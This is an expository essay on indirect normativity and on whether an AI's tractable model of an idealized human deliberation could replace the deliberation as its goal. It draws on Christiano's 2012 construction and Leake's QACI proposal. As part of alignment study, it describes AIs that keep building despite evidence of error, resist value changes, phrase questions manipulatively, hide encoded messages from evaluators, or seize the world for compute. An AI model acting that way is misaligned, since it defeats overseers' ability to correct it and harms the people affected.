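# When an AI pursues its own model of an idealized human deliberation instead of the deliberation

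## An instruction to follow the outcome of an idealized deliberation

Indirect normativity is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. Designers who take this approach describe a process for arriving at values and instruct the AI to adopt whatever values that process would produce, instead of writing down the values directly. *Indirect normativity*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, gives the example of whatever a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who discusses the approach in *Superintelligence* (2014).

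Some proposals of this kind would have an AI follow the outcome of an idealized deliberation, a hypothetical process in which simulated people reflect with as much time and computing power as the definition allows. No AI could carry out such a deliberation, so an AI with this goal has to use a model of it that takes less computation and will be wrong in places.

### Why define a goal indirectly

Written goals tend to leave out conditions people never thought to state. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates this with an imaginary machine, the Outcome Pump, which resets time until events satisfy a condition the user enters. A user whose mother is inside a burning building asks for her to be outside it. An explosion that scatters the building would satisfy the condition. If the user rules out explosions, the mother may fall from a second-story window and break her neck, which also leaves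 her outside. Each added clause excludes one bad outcome, so the user would have to foresee all the others.

Even a complete list of values would reflect only one time and place. Nielsen (2026), in *The Unimagined Good*, points out that slavery went almost unquestioned until Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop, condemned it in 379. An AI built a century earlier to hold the values of its day forever would have protected slavery. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) draws the usual conclusion that an AI should learn a method for revising ethical beliefs instead of a fixed set of them, but doubts that this makes the task easier, because philosophers also disagree about method. This doubt applies most to designers who must choose the method themselves. If the simulated people choose it, the designers can leave much of that dispute open, though they still pick the people and the conditions for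 their deliberation. A commenter on the forum post *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* liked Paul Christiano's design, described below, partly because it relies on few positions on meta-ethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true.

On one philosophical view, which *On the limits of idealized values* calls idealizing subjectivism, something has intrinsic value for a person if, and because, that person would hold certain attitudes toward it after some process of idealization. The essay questions the authority of a person's idealized self, arguing that it cannot settle what the person should value unless the person lets it. A designer can use idealized reflection to specify a goal without holding this view. Christiano's own reason for using it was practical. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, Christiano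 wrote that people facing a possible catastrophe do well to concentrate on avoiding it and to delegate what philosophical work they can to someone with more time. In this case, they would delegate it to a hypothetical person who exists only in a mathematical definition.

### Christiano's 2012 construction

As far as Christiano knew, the design in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without any caveats. Christiano did not think the design adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

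The construction begins with a mathematical description of one person's brain, which Christiano labels H. Nobody writes this description by hand. The designers record data about a real person, and the definition picks out a model that explains the data. In *What is paul-boxing?*, a later exchange about the proposal, Christiano describes the idea as putting a person in a box and taking "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior". Finding that model would take a brute-force search through possible programs, far beyond any real computer. For a definition this does not matter: it is enough that the search has an answer. (Christiano has since said that the box was never necessary, and has reformulated the approach.)

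Some months earlier, Christiano (2011) had warned in *Hazards for formal specifications* that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the simplest specification of a person's behavior may amount to a description of the whole universe. The standard measure of simplicity here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. A program that describes the whole universe would reproduce the data about the person's behavior without isolating anything about the person.

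The second ingredient, T, is the simulated person's working environment, an idealized computer with unlimited resources. It is easy to define formally. In the LessWrong discussion, Christiano says that the definition of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, would do, as would a specification of Python running with unlimited memory. Programs that never finish need some care, since the person might hang the terminal by accident. Christiano suggests letting the person run anything that takes less than, say, a million years. But the person must eventually be free to run computations of any length, so no fixed cutoff can be permanent.

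The definition then sets H to work with T. Christiano illustrated this informally with a person who thinks about a question for a hundred years. One reader objected that a prisoner in a box would grow resentful or ill, and might give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would probably begin by making a very pleasant place to work. The person could also create colleagues by copying themselves or simulating other people. The definition starts from a single brain, but the deliberation may come to involve a whole society and any programs its members write.

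The process outputs a single number at the end, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. The AI can affect the output of this fixed mathematical process because the deliberators can simulate the AI and its surroundings, work out what it does, and let the number depend on that. If they want the AI to replace itself with a better-designed successor, they can make the number high if it does so. Some participants in the discussion worried that the AI could use this dependence to steer the deliberators toward a goal that is easy to satisfy. Others answered that the process should take no input from the AI and should not simulate it until the deliberators know how to do so safely.

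The output plays the same role whether it is a number that depends on the AI's conduct, a utility function (a rule that assigns a value to every possible outcome) or a score for each action. U stands for this output, the verdict of the deliberation, and U(*a*) for the value it gives to an action *a*.

Several objections in the discussion concern the quality of U. The deliberators' values might drift over so long a time. Christiano raised the possibility that they might realize they are hypothetical and come to care about different things. They might also conclude that selfishness is correct and have the AI serve them instead of the living. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that every simplification in the brain model is implicitly an ethical decision. For example, hunger makes people less charitable, which is a reason to leave it out of H, but the capacity to go hungry may also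 be part of what lets people feel for others. These objections, if correct, show that U is a bad thing to pursue. A separate problem is that an AI instructed to pursue U might not do so, even if U were perfect.

### Question-answer counterfactual intervals

In 2022 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake proposed another definition of this type, the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. It replaces the brain model with an actual stretch of a person's life. A program generates a large file of random text, the "question", and sends it to a user's computer. The user opens it, thinks for a day, and sends back a file of their own, the "answer". The main part of the AI starts only after the answer arrives.

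The random text only marks a place in the world's history where a different text could have been. The AI's goal depends on a counterfactual answer, the one the user would have given if the file had contained a different question. Suppose that question asks for a utility function that represents human values. One day is too short to answer it, so the user can write down some progress and request another round. The definition then supposes that the same user, on the same day, had found those notes in the file. The rounds continue until an answer begins with an agreed phrase declaring the work finished, followed by a piece of formal mathematics. Each round is an ordinary day in an ordinary person's life, but the user can request as many rounds as they like, and the notes may include software for later rounds to use.

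Leake and Persson, at the research group Orthogonal, later wrote the proposal out in mathematical notation. In their version, the final answer is a formula that gives each available action a score between 0 and 1. Most of the mathematics defines how to locate the question and the answer within a mathematical description of the universe, and what it means to replace one file with another of the same length while changing as little else as possible. Since more than one description of physics and more than one way of locating the files will fit, the definition combines the resulting scores, in the simplest variant by averaging them. QACI's target is therefore a weighted mixture even for an AI that could calculate it exactly.

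Both proposals protect the deliberation by keeping the AI out of it. In QACI, the user's day was over before the AI began to run, so the AI has no ordinary way of influencing what the user was like. It can still be mistaken about what that user would have written. Leake allowed that the AI might simulate the user in detail or only make rough guesses, and expected a well-designed AI to put as much computation into guessing as the decision required. Such an AI would have no reason to bias its simulation toward convenient answers, because it aims to find the real answer. The proposal relies on the AI having that aim, but it is disputed whether an AI built to this definition would have it.

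### A verdict that is fixed but out of reach

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's U to a mathematical statement such as "let *n* be the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)". The definition is simple and picks out exactly one number, but nobody will ever write *n* down because it has more than 10^29 digits. Nobody can say whether *n* is odd or even, so a sensible person would give the two possibilities equal odds, although one of them is certainly true and no observation of the world bears on which. This is called logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about a fact that is fixed by a definition but would take too much computation to determine.

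People can know a great deal about a value without knowing it exactly. The prime number theorem gives the size of *n* to within a tiny fraction. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* gives another example, a machine that writes about 4.64 × 10^1439 ones on its tape before it halts. No physical computer could print that many symbols, so people worked out the figure by reasoning about the machine's rules. The essay compares the machine to a person's morality, which it describes as a compact specification whose consequences can surprise its owner.

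Christiano relies on the same possibility. He concedes in the 2012 post that an AI that maximizes U cannot grasp the exact form of U, but says it can have "well-founded beliefs about U". People can tell, without simulating anyone, that the deliberators would almost certainly condemn torture. An AI that reasons as well as people do could reach the same belief and act on it. One participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that such an AI could start on weak hardware, since it needs only to reason about the program's likely outputs. Another feared that reasoning would not get far enough in practice, and that the AI might consume enormous resources trying to compute the result.

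The comparison with prime numbers doesn't extend to how far an estimate can be trusted. A theorem limits the error in an estimate of *n*, but no theorem limits the error in a guess about what a person would conclude after centuries of reflection. Torture is an easy case because almost any plausible model of the deliberators gives the same answer. But people would want an idealized deliberation for the questions that confuse or divide them today, and on those questions plausible models give different answers.

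An argument from the LessWrong discussion holds that an AI can have a precise definition of something and still be unable to learn much about it. Suppose the designers replace the brain data they give the AI with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the data, from which no feasible calculation can recover the data. They amend the definition of H so that it first recovers the data by brute force and then proceeds as before. U is unchanged, but an AI that reasons only from the formal definition can no longer work out even that the deliberators would oppose torture. The reply was that the AI could borrow the models that people have of one another, or ask people directly. The critic answered that the AI would already need a usable model of a human being to borrow those models, and that nobody knows how to define "torture" formally so that the AI could ask about it.

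An AI that had learned about people from other sources, such as a large body of human writing, could form better beliefs about U. But these beliefs would come mostly from those sources and from how the AI generalizes, and the formal definition would add little beyond the instruction to care about the result.

Whatever supplies these beliefs is the surrogate: the tractable model that the AI uses in place of the deliberation, and from which it gets its estimates of U. It could be a predictor trained on the user's real answers, or a shortened simulation, or a collection of general beliefs about what thoughtful people approve of. If Û(*a*) is the value that the surrogate gives to an action *a*, the approximation error for that action is

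e(*a*) = Û(*a*) − U(*a*).

Suppose the deliberators would score an action at 0.3 and the surrogate scores it at 0.8. The AI then overrates the action by 0.5. It knows the 0.8 but has no way to look up the 0.3, so it cannot find this error by subtraction.

An AI may also have several hypotheses about the verdict, each with some probability. A best-guess maximizer takes the action that scores highest under its single most probable model of the deliberation. An expected-value maximizer takes the action with the highest average score across all its hypotheses, weighted by their probability. Leake and Persson mean the second kind when they describe their AI as making a "high-expected-score guess". For such an AI, the surrogate is the entire weighted collection of hypotheses, which can also be wrong if it gives the truth too little weight or leaves it out.

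An AI that acts on a surrogate could be pursuing either the verdict or the surrogate itself. Acting on a model does not settle which, because everyone who pursues a goal does that. A sailor who steers by a chart shows that he is trying to reach the harbor, rather than a mark on paper, by trusting the coastline when the chart turns out to be wrong. An AI with U as its goal has no such check, because it never observes the finished deliberation. It can only compare its estimates or spend more computation on a better one. Its choices might follow the surrogate even where the surrogate departs from U, with no tendency in the AI to correct this. This failure is replacement, and from the outside an AI in that state could look for a long time just like one doing its best to follow the deliberators.

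## The view that the AI's model replaces the deliberation as its goal

An AI whose stated goal is U has to act on something it can compute. Critics of proposals like Christiano's suspect that this computable stand-in would become the AI's real goal, and that the definition of the deliberation would then no longer affect what the AI does. They begin by arguing that it is hard to say what a good model of the deliberation would be.

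### What makes an approximate prediction valid

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, raised this difficulty in an online discussion with Christiano. Kosoy wrote that predicting a very long deliberation exactly may be infeasible, and that it is hard to specify what makes an approximate prediction valid without specifying the goal in some other way. Kosoy still thought the approach was worth exploring.

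One hypothetical surrogate scores every action 0.05 too high. Another scores every action correctly except one in a million, which it scores 0.9 too high. The second has a far smaller average error, but it could lead an AI to choose a terrible action. The first ranks all the actions correctly, so an AI that follows it will choose the best one. A designer has to decide which errors matter before calling either surrogate the better approximation. That depends on which actions the AI will consider and how bad their results would be, and the deliberation was supposed to settle how bad they would be.

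A formal theory of approximation might seem to avoid this problem. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) develops one, defining the best estimate that a reasoner with limited computing power can give under logical uncertainty, for example about whether the number on a passing car's license plate is prime.

To make this precise, let *f*(*x*) be the true answer to a question *x*, and let D be a probability distribution over questions. An efficient algorithm P is an optimal estimator if every other efficient algorithm Q satisfies

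E[(P(*x*) − *f*(*x*))²] ≤ E[(Q(*x*) − *f*(*x*))²] + ε,

where E is the average over questions drawn from D, and ε is an amount small enough to ignore. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. In other words, no efficient rival has a noticeably smaller average squared error.

This definition specifies what a valid approximation is without referring to values, but it is of limited use for a deliberation. An estimator can be optimal on average over D and still make huge errors on questions that are rare under D, so choosing D again means deciding which questions matter. An optimal estimator may also be useless. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most cryptographers believe, then for some yes-or-no problems no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than answering "one half" every time.

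Someone also has to find the estimator. Kosoy proves that estimators of a certain type exist for every problem, as long as the algorithm receives a short string of "advice" that picks out the best program. The proof gives no practical way to obtain the advice, and Kosoy pointed out in the discussion that finding it can take as much computation as computing the answers themselves. If one can sample questions together with unbiased estimates of their answers, a learner can instead try every short program on the samples and keep the one with the smallest error. That method doesn't work here, because nobody can run the deliberation to sample its verdicts. Kosoy argued that, to the AI, Christiano's construction is in effect an arbitrary program that takes far too much computation to run and has no evident structure that a predictor could exploit.

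Christiano answered that the AI should maximize U given its uncertainty about U, rather than try to predict U. The AI would still need a way to get sensible probabilities.

### The missing feedback

In the same discussion, the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor made a related objection to a plan by Kosoy for inferring a person's values from observations of the person or from a description of their brain. Taylor wrote that if the inference procedure were wrong, there would be no way to tell, because nothing provides feedback. Its designers would more or less have to solve cognitive science on the first attempt. Researchers can, however, compare short-term predictions of human behavior with what people do, so it matters less if the predictor starts out somewhat wrong.

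Part of this objection does not apply to Christiano's design. Inferring values is especially hard because, as *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* argues, even complete knowledge of a person's behavior does not determine their values. An idealized deliberation avoids that step, since its output is something the simulated people write, and writing is behavior. But no one will ever observe that behavior. Researchers can test a surrogate on what people conclude after a day of thought but not on what they would conclude after a thousand years, and a good record on the first task is only indirect evidence about the second.

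Feedback becomes scarce even for deliberations much shorter than a thousand years. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) is about predicting the slow judgments that go into medical advice, hiring and criminal verdicts. A video site can train its recommendations on clicks, which take people about a second, but a careful judgment might take an expert two hours and cost perhaps $100. A million such judgments would cost $100 million, and each would still reflect only two hours of thought. Better AI does not remove this cost, because the examples are a check on the AI only if they come from people.

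Kosoy agreed that testing was very hard, and suggested that a powerful mathematical AI could use the utility function under test to rank simple, formally described scenarios, so that people could check whether the ranking was sensible. Kosoy said this would work only for fairly simple scenarios, so the test could still miss many complicated ways an AI might satisfy the function that nobody wanted.

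### An error that familiar cases cannot reveal

Suppose a town asks an AI to manage its river the way an idealized deliberation would favor. The deliberators would score each project by the share of households it helps, and would subtract 0.5 if the town could never undo it. The AI's model of the deliberation was trained on thousands of past projects, all reversible, so it scores a project only by the share of households it helps.

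| Project | Can the town undo it? | Surrogate's score (Û) | Deliberators' score (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the pipes | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dig new wells | Yes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Build a canal | Yes | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Dam the river and flood a valley | No | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The surrogate makes no errors on the first three projects, or on any project in the town's records. It then recommends the dam, which the deliberators would rank last. More records of reversible projects would not help, because they fit a penalty of zero exactly as well as a penalty of 0.5. An AI with only those records has to get its view of irreversible projects from another source.

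An AI powerful enough to be worth giving such a goal would constantly meet new cases. *Why we need a theory of human values* points out that the usual methods of working out what people want, such as watching their choices, asking them or finding out what they regret, roughly agree in everyday situations but can conflict in extreme ones. An AI could put people in situations that are extreme by today's standards, and people would want it to, for example by ending absolute poverty. The cases in which a surrogate has been shown to work are therefore a poor sample of the cases in which the AI will use it.

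So far the river AI has only made an error. Its model of the deliberation could also replace the deliberation as its goal in at least three ways.

### Replacement by training

Suppose the designers train the river AI by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and an algorithm adjusts it to make highly rewarded actions more likely. They want to reward each action by its U, but nobody can compute U. So they collect human judgments, fit a predictor to them, and use the predictor's score Û as the reward. The algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the system toward actions with a high Û.

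This procedure never uses U. If the deliberators would have condemned everything the predictor scores highly, the system would still have received the same sequence of rewards and come out of training exactly the same. Training therefore cannot favor a system that pursues U over one that pursues Û. If the two scores differ on some action during training, the system that pursues Û gets the higher reward.

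Christiano accepted a version of this point in the exchange with Kosoy. Christiano wrote that designers can train a predictor to make an honest effort to predict U, but that this is not enough to train a system to make an honest effort to maximize U. A sufficiently good predictor could supply the reward, but in general no such predictor exists. Christiano's example was a person who strongly objects to any output that contains a secretly encoded message. Some systems will reliably produce such messages and should get low scores. But if the evaluator cannot tell the messages from random text, these systems will get the same reward as harmless ones, even though the evaluator knows exactly what the person objects to.

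The predictor may also have a goal inside it, a possibility Taylor described in another discussion. To predict what someone will write after two weeks of thought, a system with limited computing power has to decide which lines of thought are worth following, so it has to be a competent planner. It might guess what the person is trying to achieve and then plan toward that. If it is better at planning than at guessing objectives, it could predict well throughout training and later produce a skillful plan for the wrong objective. Taylor thought a very accurate predictor would be safe but worried about partly accurate ones. Any feasible predictor of a very long deliberation would be partly accurate at best.

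This route has a gap, because the reward does not fully determine what a system learns to pursue. A system trained on a lot of text about people may have some concept of what they would conclude on reflection. It could learn to pursue that instead, since this would earn the same reward whenever Û and U agree. Training neither rules this out nor favors it, so the result would depend on the system's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to learn some generalizations over others.

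### Replacement by design

A best-guess maximizer is uncertain about the deliberation but acts only on its most probable model. Suppose the river AI has three models of the deliberators. It assigns a probability of 40% to a model with no penalty for irreversible projects, 35% to one with a penalty of 0.5, and 25% to one with a penalty of 0.8. The most probable model scores the dam at 0.8 and the canal at 0.7, so the AI builds the dam, even though its own probabilities imply a 60% chance that the deliberators would prefer the canal. The dam's average score over the three models is only 0.425.

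The AI makes the same choice as one that was certain of the first model, or one that wanted only to help as many households as possible. Like them, it sees no value in checking which of the three models is right. Suppose a month of extra computation would settle the question. By the AI's own probabilities, waiting for the answer and then choosing would give an average score of 0.74, much better than building the dam at once. But a best-guess maximizer evaluates the delay with its most probable model, under which the dam is already the best project and a month of checking can only postpone it.

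This is a weaker form of replacement than the one that training can produce. If new evidence happened to make another model the most probable, the AI would switch to the canal, but only if its designers had it repeat the guess before each decision instead of guessing once and keeping the result. In both cases the AI has no reason to look for such evidence, and a dam is hard to undo once the valley has flooded.

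### Replacement by succession

An AI that has the deliberation as its goal might still pass on a different goal to a later AI. Suppose the river AI spends a year estimating what the deliberators would want and stores the result as a formula that scores each project by the share of households it helps. The small controllers at the pumps cannot repeat a year of computation, so engineers give them the formula. Later, the engineers train a new river AI with the stored scores as its reward, because the scores take little computation and have worked well. The first AI used the formula because it seemed to match the deliberators' verdict, but the new one may have the formula itself as its goal, even though nobody decided to abandon the deliberation. In that case, if historians discover that the first AI misjudged the deliberators, the new AI has no reason to change.

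The AI may even have a reason to resist changes to its values. Armstrong (2015) notes in *Motivated Value Selection* that preserving its current values is useful to an agent with almost any values, because if it comes to want other things, it will do less for what it wants now. Armstrong is especially concerned with agents that learn their values partly by asking people. Such an agent might avoid a question, or phrase it to get a different answer, if it expected the honest answer to change its values in a way it doesn't currently want. An AI that had inherited the formula could therefore be a poor judge of whether anyone should reopen the original estimate.

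Something similar happens to people when a simplified measure displaces the richer value it was meant to track, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls "value capture." Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives the example of an academic department that measures its research by counting publications. At first the count goes up because the department does more good research. Eventually its members flood the journals with variations of the same paper. Neth also notes that such measures help people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure. Engineers would store the river AI's formula for the same reason.

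Replacement through succession is less likely if the first AI really does pursue U and controls what it passes on. It would expect a successor with a fixed formula to serve U badly whenever the formula was wrong, so it would have a reason to pass on the definition of the deliberation along with its estimate. The danger is greater if people give the successor only the formula, if the successor is too small to work with the definition, or if the first AI was already a best-guess maximizer and so would see nothing wrong with the formula.

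### Why nothing would give the error away

No later event can contradict the river AI's prediction that the deliberators would approve of the dam. If the dam held and every household got its water, the AI would record a complete success.

Asking the AI would not help much. If an inspector asks whether the deliberators would approve of the dam, the AI has to consult the same model of the deliberators that led it to choose the dam, so it answers yes. The answer may be sincere, but it only reports what the AI believes about U, which is where the error lies. The inspector might also ask about a hundred old projects and get a correct answer each time without finding the error. Inspectors with access to the AI's internal workings, or with carefully chosen test cases, might do better.

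Complaints from living people are a less reliable warning than they seem. Suppose the residents of the valley protest. If the river AI's goal were to satisfy them, the protest would be direct evidence of failure. But its goal is what people would conclude after immense reflection, which the residents have not had. The AI might treat their protest as strong evidence about the deliberators' view or as a first reaction that people would outgrow, and it uses the surrogate to decide which.

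### The difference between a mistake and a replacement

An AI that builds the wrong dam may have made a mistake about U without having replaced it as its goal. The difference is in what the AI would do if it learned of the error. Suppose two AIs have behaved identically until, halfway through construction, engineers show them a much better simulation of the deliberators, in which they object to flooding the valley forever. The first AI, which was only mistaken about U, stops work and starts planning a canal. The second, which had replaced U with the surrogate, examines the simulation and agrees that the deliberators would object, but goes on building because the dam will still help the most households.

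An AI can know the deliberation perfectly and still have its own model as its goal. It may be able to describe the deliberators' verdict better than any human could, just as a tax lawyer can know what a law was meant to achieve and still work only with its wording. More information will therefore correct an AI's mistakes about the deliberation, but it will not make the deliberation the AI's goal again.

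Some cases are harder to classify. A third AI might be willing to stop if it became convinced of its error, but use the surrogate to judge all evidence about the deliberators. When the new simulation disagrees with its model, it concludes that the engineers must have made a programming error. Judging evidence this way keeps it from ever being convinced that it is wrong. Strictly speaking, this AI still pursues U but is mistaken about it. For the people in the valley, the result is the same as if its goal had been replaced. The difference would matter to the engineers, because this AI might respond to better evidence or a better way of weighing it, whereas the AI with the replaced goal would need a new goal.

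### The reply that all agents act on estimates

A natural objection is that this account would imply that every agent's model replaces its goal, since every agent acts on a model. But a sailor who steers by a chart is still trying to reach the harbor. On this view, the river AI is another agent with an imperfect model, and the remedy is a better model.

A careful version of this idea appears in a 2015 exchange on Arbital, a website explaining mathematics and AI alignment. It compares two imaginary genies, one that asks its human operator before acting and another that predicts the operator's answers and acts on the predictions. The claim was that the second genie would fail catastrophically only if it made an inaccurate prediction or the first would have failed catastrophically too. If so, predicting the operator's answers instead of asking adds no danger apart from ordinary prediction errors.

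The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) replied that this seems true "so long as nothing goes wrong", and described what could. An operator who has really answered 99 questions knows about them when the hundredth arrives. If the genie only simulated the first 99, the real operator doesn't know about them and may behave differently. The genie might also say different things to the simulated operator than it would have said to the real one, and some of these could be manipulative in ways the real consultation would not have been. Yudkowsky was writing about short exchanges with a living person, whom the genie could still ask. An AI that models an idealized deliberation has no real operator to ask, so nobody can confirm the condition that its predictions are accurate.

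The comparison with the sailor has a similar weakness, because the river AI has nothing like a coastline to check its model against. The fact that all agents act on estimates also doesn't show that they all keep their original goals. The department that counts publications first used the count to estimate something it cared about, but over time the count became its goal.

The reply refutes the simplest version of the replacement view, on which an AI pursues its model merely because it has to use one. The three routes do not depend on that version. Each is a particular way of building or copying an AI that leaves it with nothing that could overrule its estimate or, in the case of the best-guess maximizer, with doubts that do not affect what it does. None of them produces an AI that keeps such doubts and lets them influence every choice.

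## The view that an AI which keeps its uncertainty still pursues the deliberation

Christiano's answer to Kosoy is that maximizing U given uncertainty about U already captures the right notion of an approximate prediction of the deliberation. If he is right, an AI that maximizes U in this way does not need one valid prediction of the deliberation.

Keeping uncertainty about U answers part of Kosoy's objection about what makes an approximation valid. An AI that weighs several hypotheses about U can use them to judge what is at stake, because each one assigns a value to every action. If an action would be a disaster under one hypothesis, that hypothesis counts heavily against the action even at a low probability. The designers do not have to rank the possible errors in advance, but they still have to give the AI a sensible way to assign probabilities.

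In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano extends the idea to how an agent should make decisions. The usual advice is to take the action with the highest expected value. Applying it requires settling what it means to suppose that the agent takes an action, and which worlds the agent should consider possible. Christiano defines the value of an action as how good Christiano would judge it to be after idealized reflection. The deliberators can then settle both questions, and an AI that does not know their conclusions "will behave sensibly in light of its uncertainty." They need only be as wise as the AI, because if they would like an action for a reason the AI cannot anticipate, that reason does not affect what the AI does. Christiano adds that this approach avoids a philosophical commitment but does not make the values easier to estimate.

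### The order of averaging and maximizing

Leake gives the same answer for QACI in terms of the order of two operations. A reader had summarized the plan as finding the best model of the simulated user, asking the model for a utility function, and looking for the action that maximizes it. Let P(M) be the probability that a model M is correct, and U(M, *a*) the value that the model's utility function gives to an action *a*. The summary then describes a best-guess maximizer:

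M₀ = argmax_M P(M), then *a* = argmax_a U(M₀, *a*),

where argmax picks out whichever M or *a* makes the expression after it largest. Leake wanted an expected-value maximizer:

*a* = argmax_a Σ_M P(M) · U(M, *a*).

An AI can pick one model of the deliberation and compare actions under that model alone, or it can average over all the models and then choose the action with the highest average utility. The second procedure needs something that can be averaged, which utility functions can be and actions such as building a dam or a canal cannot. Leake explained that this is why QACI has the simulated user provide a utility function instead of an action.

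Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, already build some of the averaging into QACI's definition. What the formulas work out to is a logical fact, and Leake, in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, leaves uncertainty about such facts to the AI. Let *w* be a hypothesis about the world, μ(*w*) its weight, and u_w the scoring function that the user would write in that world. In the simplest variant, the AI maximizes

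E[Σ_w μ(*w*) · u_w(*a*)] = Σ_w μ(*w*) · E[u_w(*a*)],

where E is the average over the AI's logical uncertainty. The two sides are equal because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The AI therefore needs only an expected score for each world, never an exact one.

These formulas also make Christiano's contrast between maximizing U and predicting it less sharp. Suppose a predictor reports, for each action separately, the average of U(*a*) over everything the AI considers possible. Taking the action with the highest prediction is then the same as maximizing expected value. Kosoy's optimal estimators aim at this very average, since it is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. Christiano's answer excludes only a predictor that settles on one complete model of the deliberation before the AI compares actions. (An imperfect estimate of the average needs a further correction,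 because the action that comes out on top is often one that the AI has overrated.)

### An example with two possible verdicts

Suppose an AI has to rid an island of malaria. Action A releases engineered mosquitoes whose offspring are sterile, which would drive a local species to extinction. Action B sprays houses with insecticide every year. The AI has two hypotheses about the deliberators' verdict. Under M1, they see nothing wrong with the extinction, and under M2, they consider it a grave wrong.

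| Action | Value under M1 (probability 0.6) | Value under M2 (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: release the mosquitoes | 10 | −100 | −34 |
| B: spray houses | 8 | 7 | 7.6 |

A best-guess maximizer considers only M1 and releases the mosquitoes. An expected-value maximizer computes 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34 for A and 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.6 for B, so it sprays. It also treats M1 as more likely, but it accepts an outcome 2 points worse if M1 is true to get one 107 points better if M2 is true.

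If *p* is the probability of M1, A has the higher expected value only when

10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) > 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *p* > 107/109, or about 0.98. An AI that puts M1 at 0.99 will release the mosquitoes, just as a best-guess maximizer would. That is a reasonable bet if the evidence supports 0.99. If the evidence supports only 0.6, averaging gives no protection, because the AI has no serious doubts to average over. People can test a weather forecaster for overconfidence by counting how often it rains, but nobody can count how often an AI is right about verdicts that never arrive.

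### Reasons to check and to wait

Doubt gives the AI a reason to improve its estimate. If it could learn the verdict before acting, it would choose A under M1 and B under M2, for an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8. This is 1.2 more than it expects from spraying at once, so it would accept any loss below 1.2 from delay or computing to learn the verdict, while a best-guess maximizer would accept none.

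An expected-value maximizer has reason to gather evidence only if the evidence could change its choice. Suppose a quick simulation of the deliberators identifies the right hypothesis 90% of the time. A result in favor of M1 would raise its probability from 0.6 to about 0.93, still below the 0.98 needed to change the AI's choice. The AI would spray whatever the result, so it has no reason to run the simulation. A simulation that was right 99% of the time could raise the probability above 0.99 and would be worth running. Overconfidence also weakens the motive to gather evidence. If the AI starts with M1 at 0.999, even learning the verdict for certain is worth only about 0.11.

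The AI also has a reason to keep its options open. If it sprays this year, it can still release the mosquitoes next year, when it may know more, but it cannot bring back an extinct species. The table leaves out this advantage of B. And if new evidence changes its probabilities enough, the AI will stop a project that has already begun, whereas an AI that had replaced U with its surrogate would continue.

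In Leake's dialogue, a character called Ritsuko points out that such an AI could learn by asking the people around it as well as by simulation, and takes this as proof that it can make reasonable guesses. She also warns that more computing power makes for better guesses, and that an AI that cared only about its mathematical problem would, if it could, take over the world and kill everyone in it to get more of it. The plan therefore confines the AI so that it can affect the world only through one action, after which it halts. The AI cannot wait a year for better evidence. Ritsuko expects its one action to launch a more capable AI, so the first AI's doubts can affect later choices only if it builds its successor to take account of them.

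### A verdict the AI never considered

Suppose there is a third possible verdict, M3, that insects suffer and that poisoning millions of them every year is terrible. Suppose also that B is worth −200 under M3. If the evidence, properly weighed, gives M3 a probability of 0.1 and doesn't change the relative probabilities of M1 and M2, the expected value of B is 0.9 × 7.6 + 0.1 × (−200) = −13.16, and doing nothing might be better than either action.

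An AI that has never thought of M3 still computes 7.6. It also sees no value in studying insect nervous systems, because nothing it could learn there would help it choose between M1 and M2. It has not replaced U as its goal, and it would take M3 into account if somebody suggested it, but until then it sprays.

Designers might tell the AI to reserve some probability for verdicts it has not thought of. It would then need to assign values to A and B under those verdicts. If the values are equal, they add the same amount to both totals and don't change which option ranks higher. If the values differ, the difference comes from the AI's prior assumptions about unknown verdicts.

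### A goal that points to an unknown verdict

*The formal goal is a pointer*, a 2024 LessWrong post by a writer using the name Morphism, defends goals of this kind. People who hear about QACI often object that no AI could do the necessary simulation, that anyone able to do it could simply upload some humans, or that the goal is not computable. Morphism replies that designers can align an AI with human values without knowing what those values are, as long as they give it a goal that strongly points to them. In Morphism's view, a self-improving AI will end up with a very good model of human values whether or not it cares about them. If the goal's definition works, the AI will soon notice that it mostly comes down to those values, and will find smarter ways to work them out than running the deliberation. If the definition fails, the AI will notice that too and maximize whatever the definition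 picks out.

A commenter connected this to a debate in the philosophy of language about how words refer to things. A person can refer to "the contents of the closed box" without knowing what is in it, and can talk about gold without knowing its atomic number. Morphism, in *All of Morphism's Comments + Replies*, also suggests that philosophy could become a prediction problem for such an AI, which would have to predict how humans would do philosophy with a lot of time and resources.

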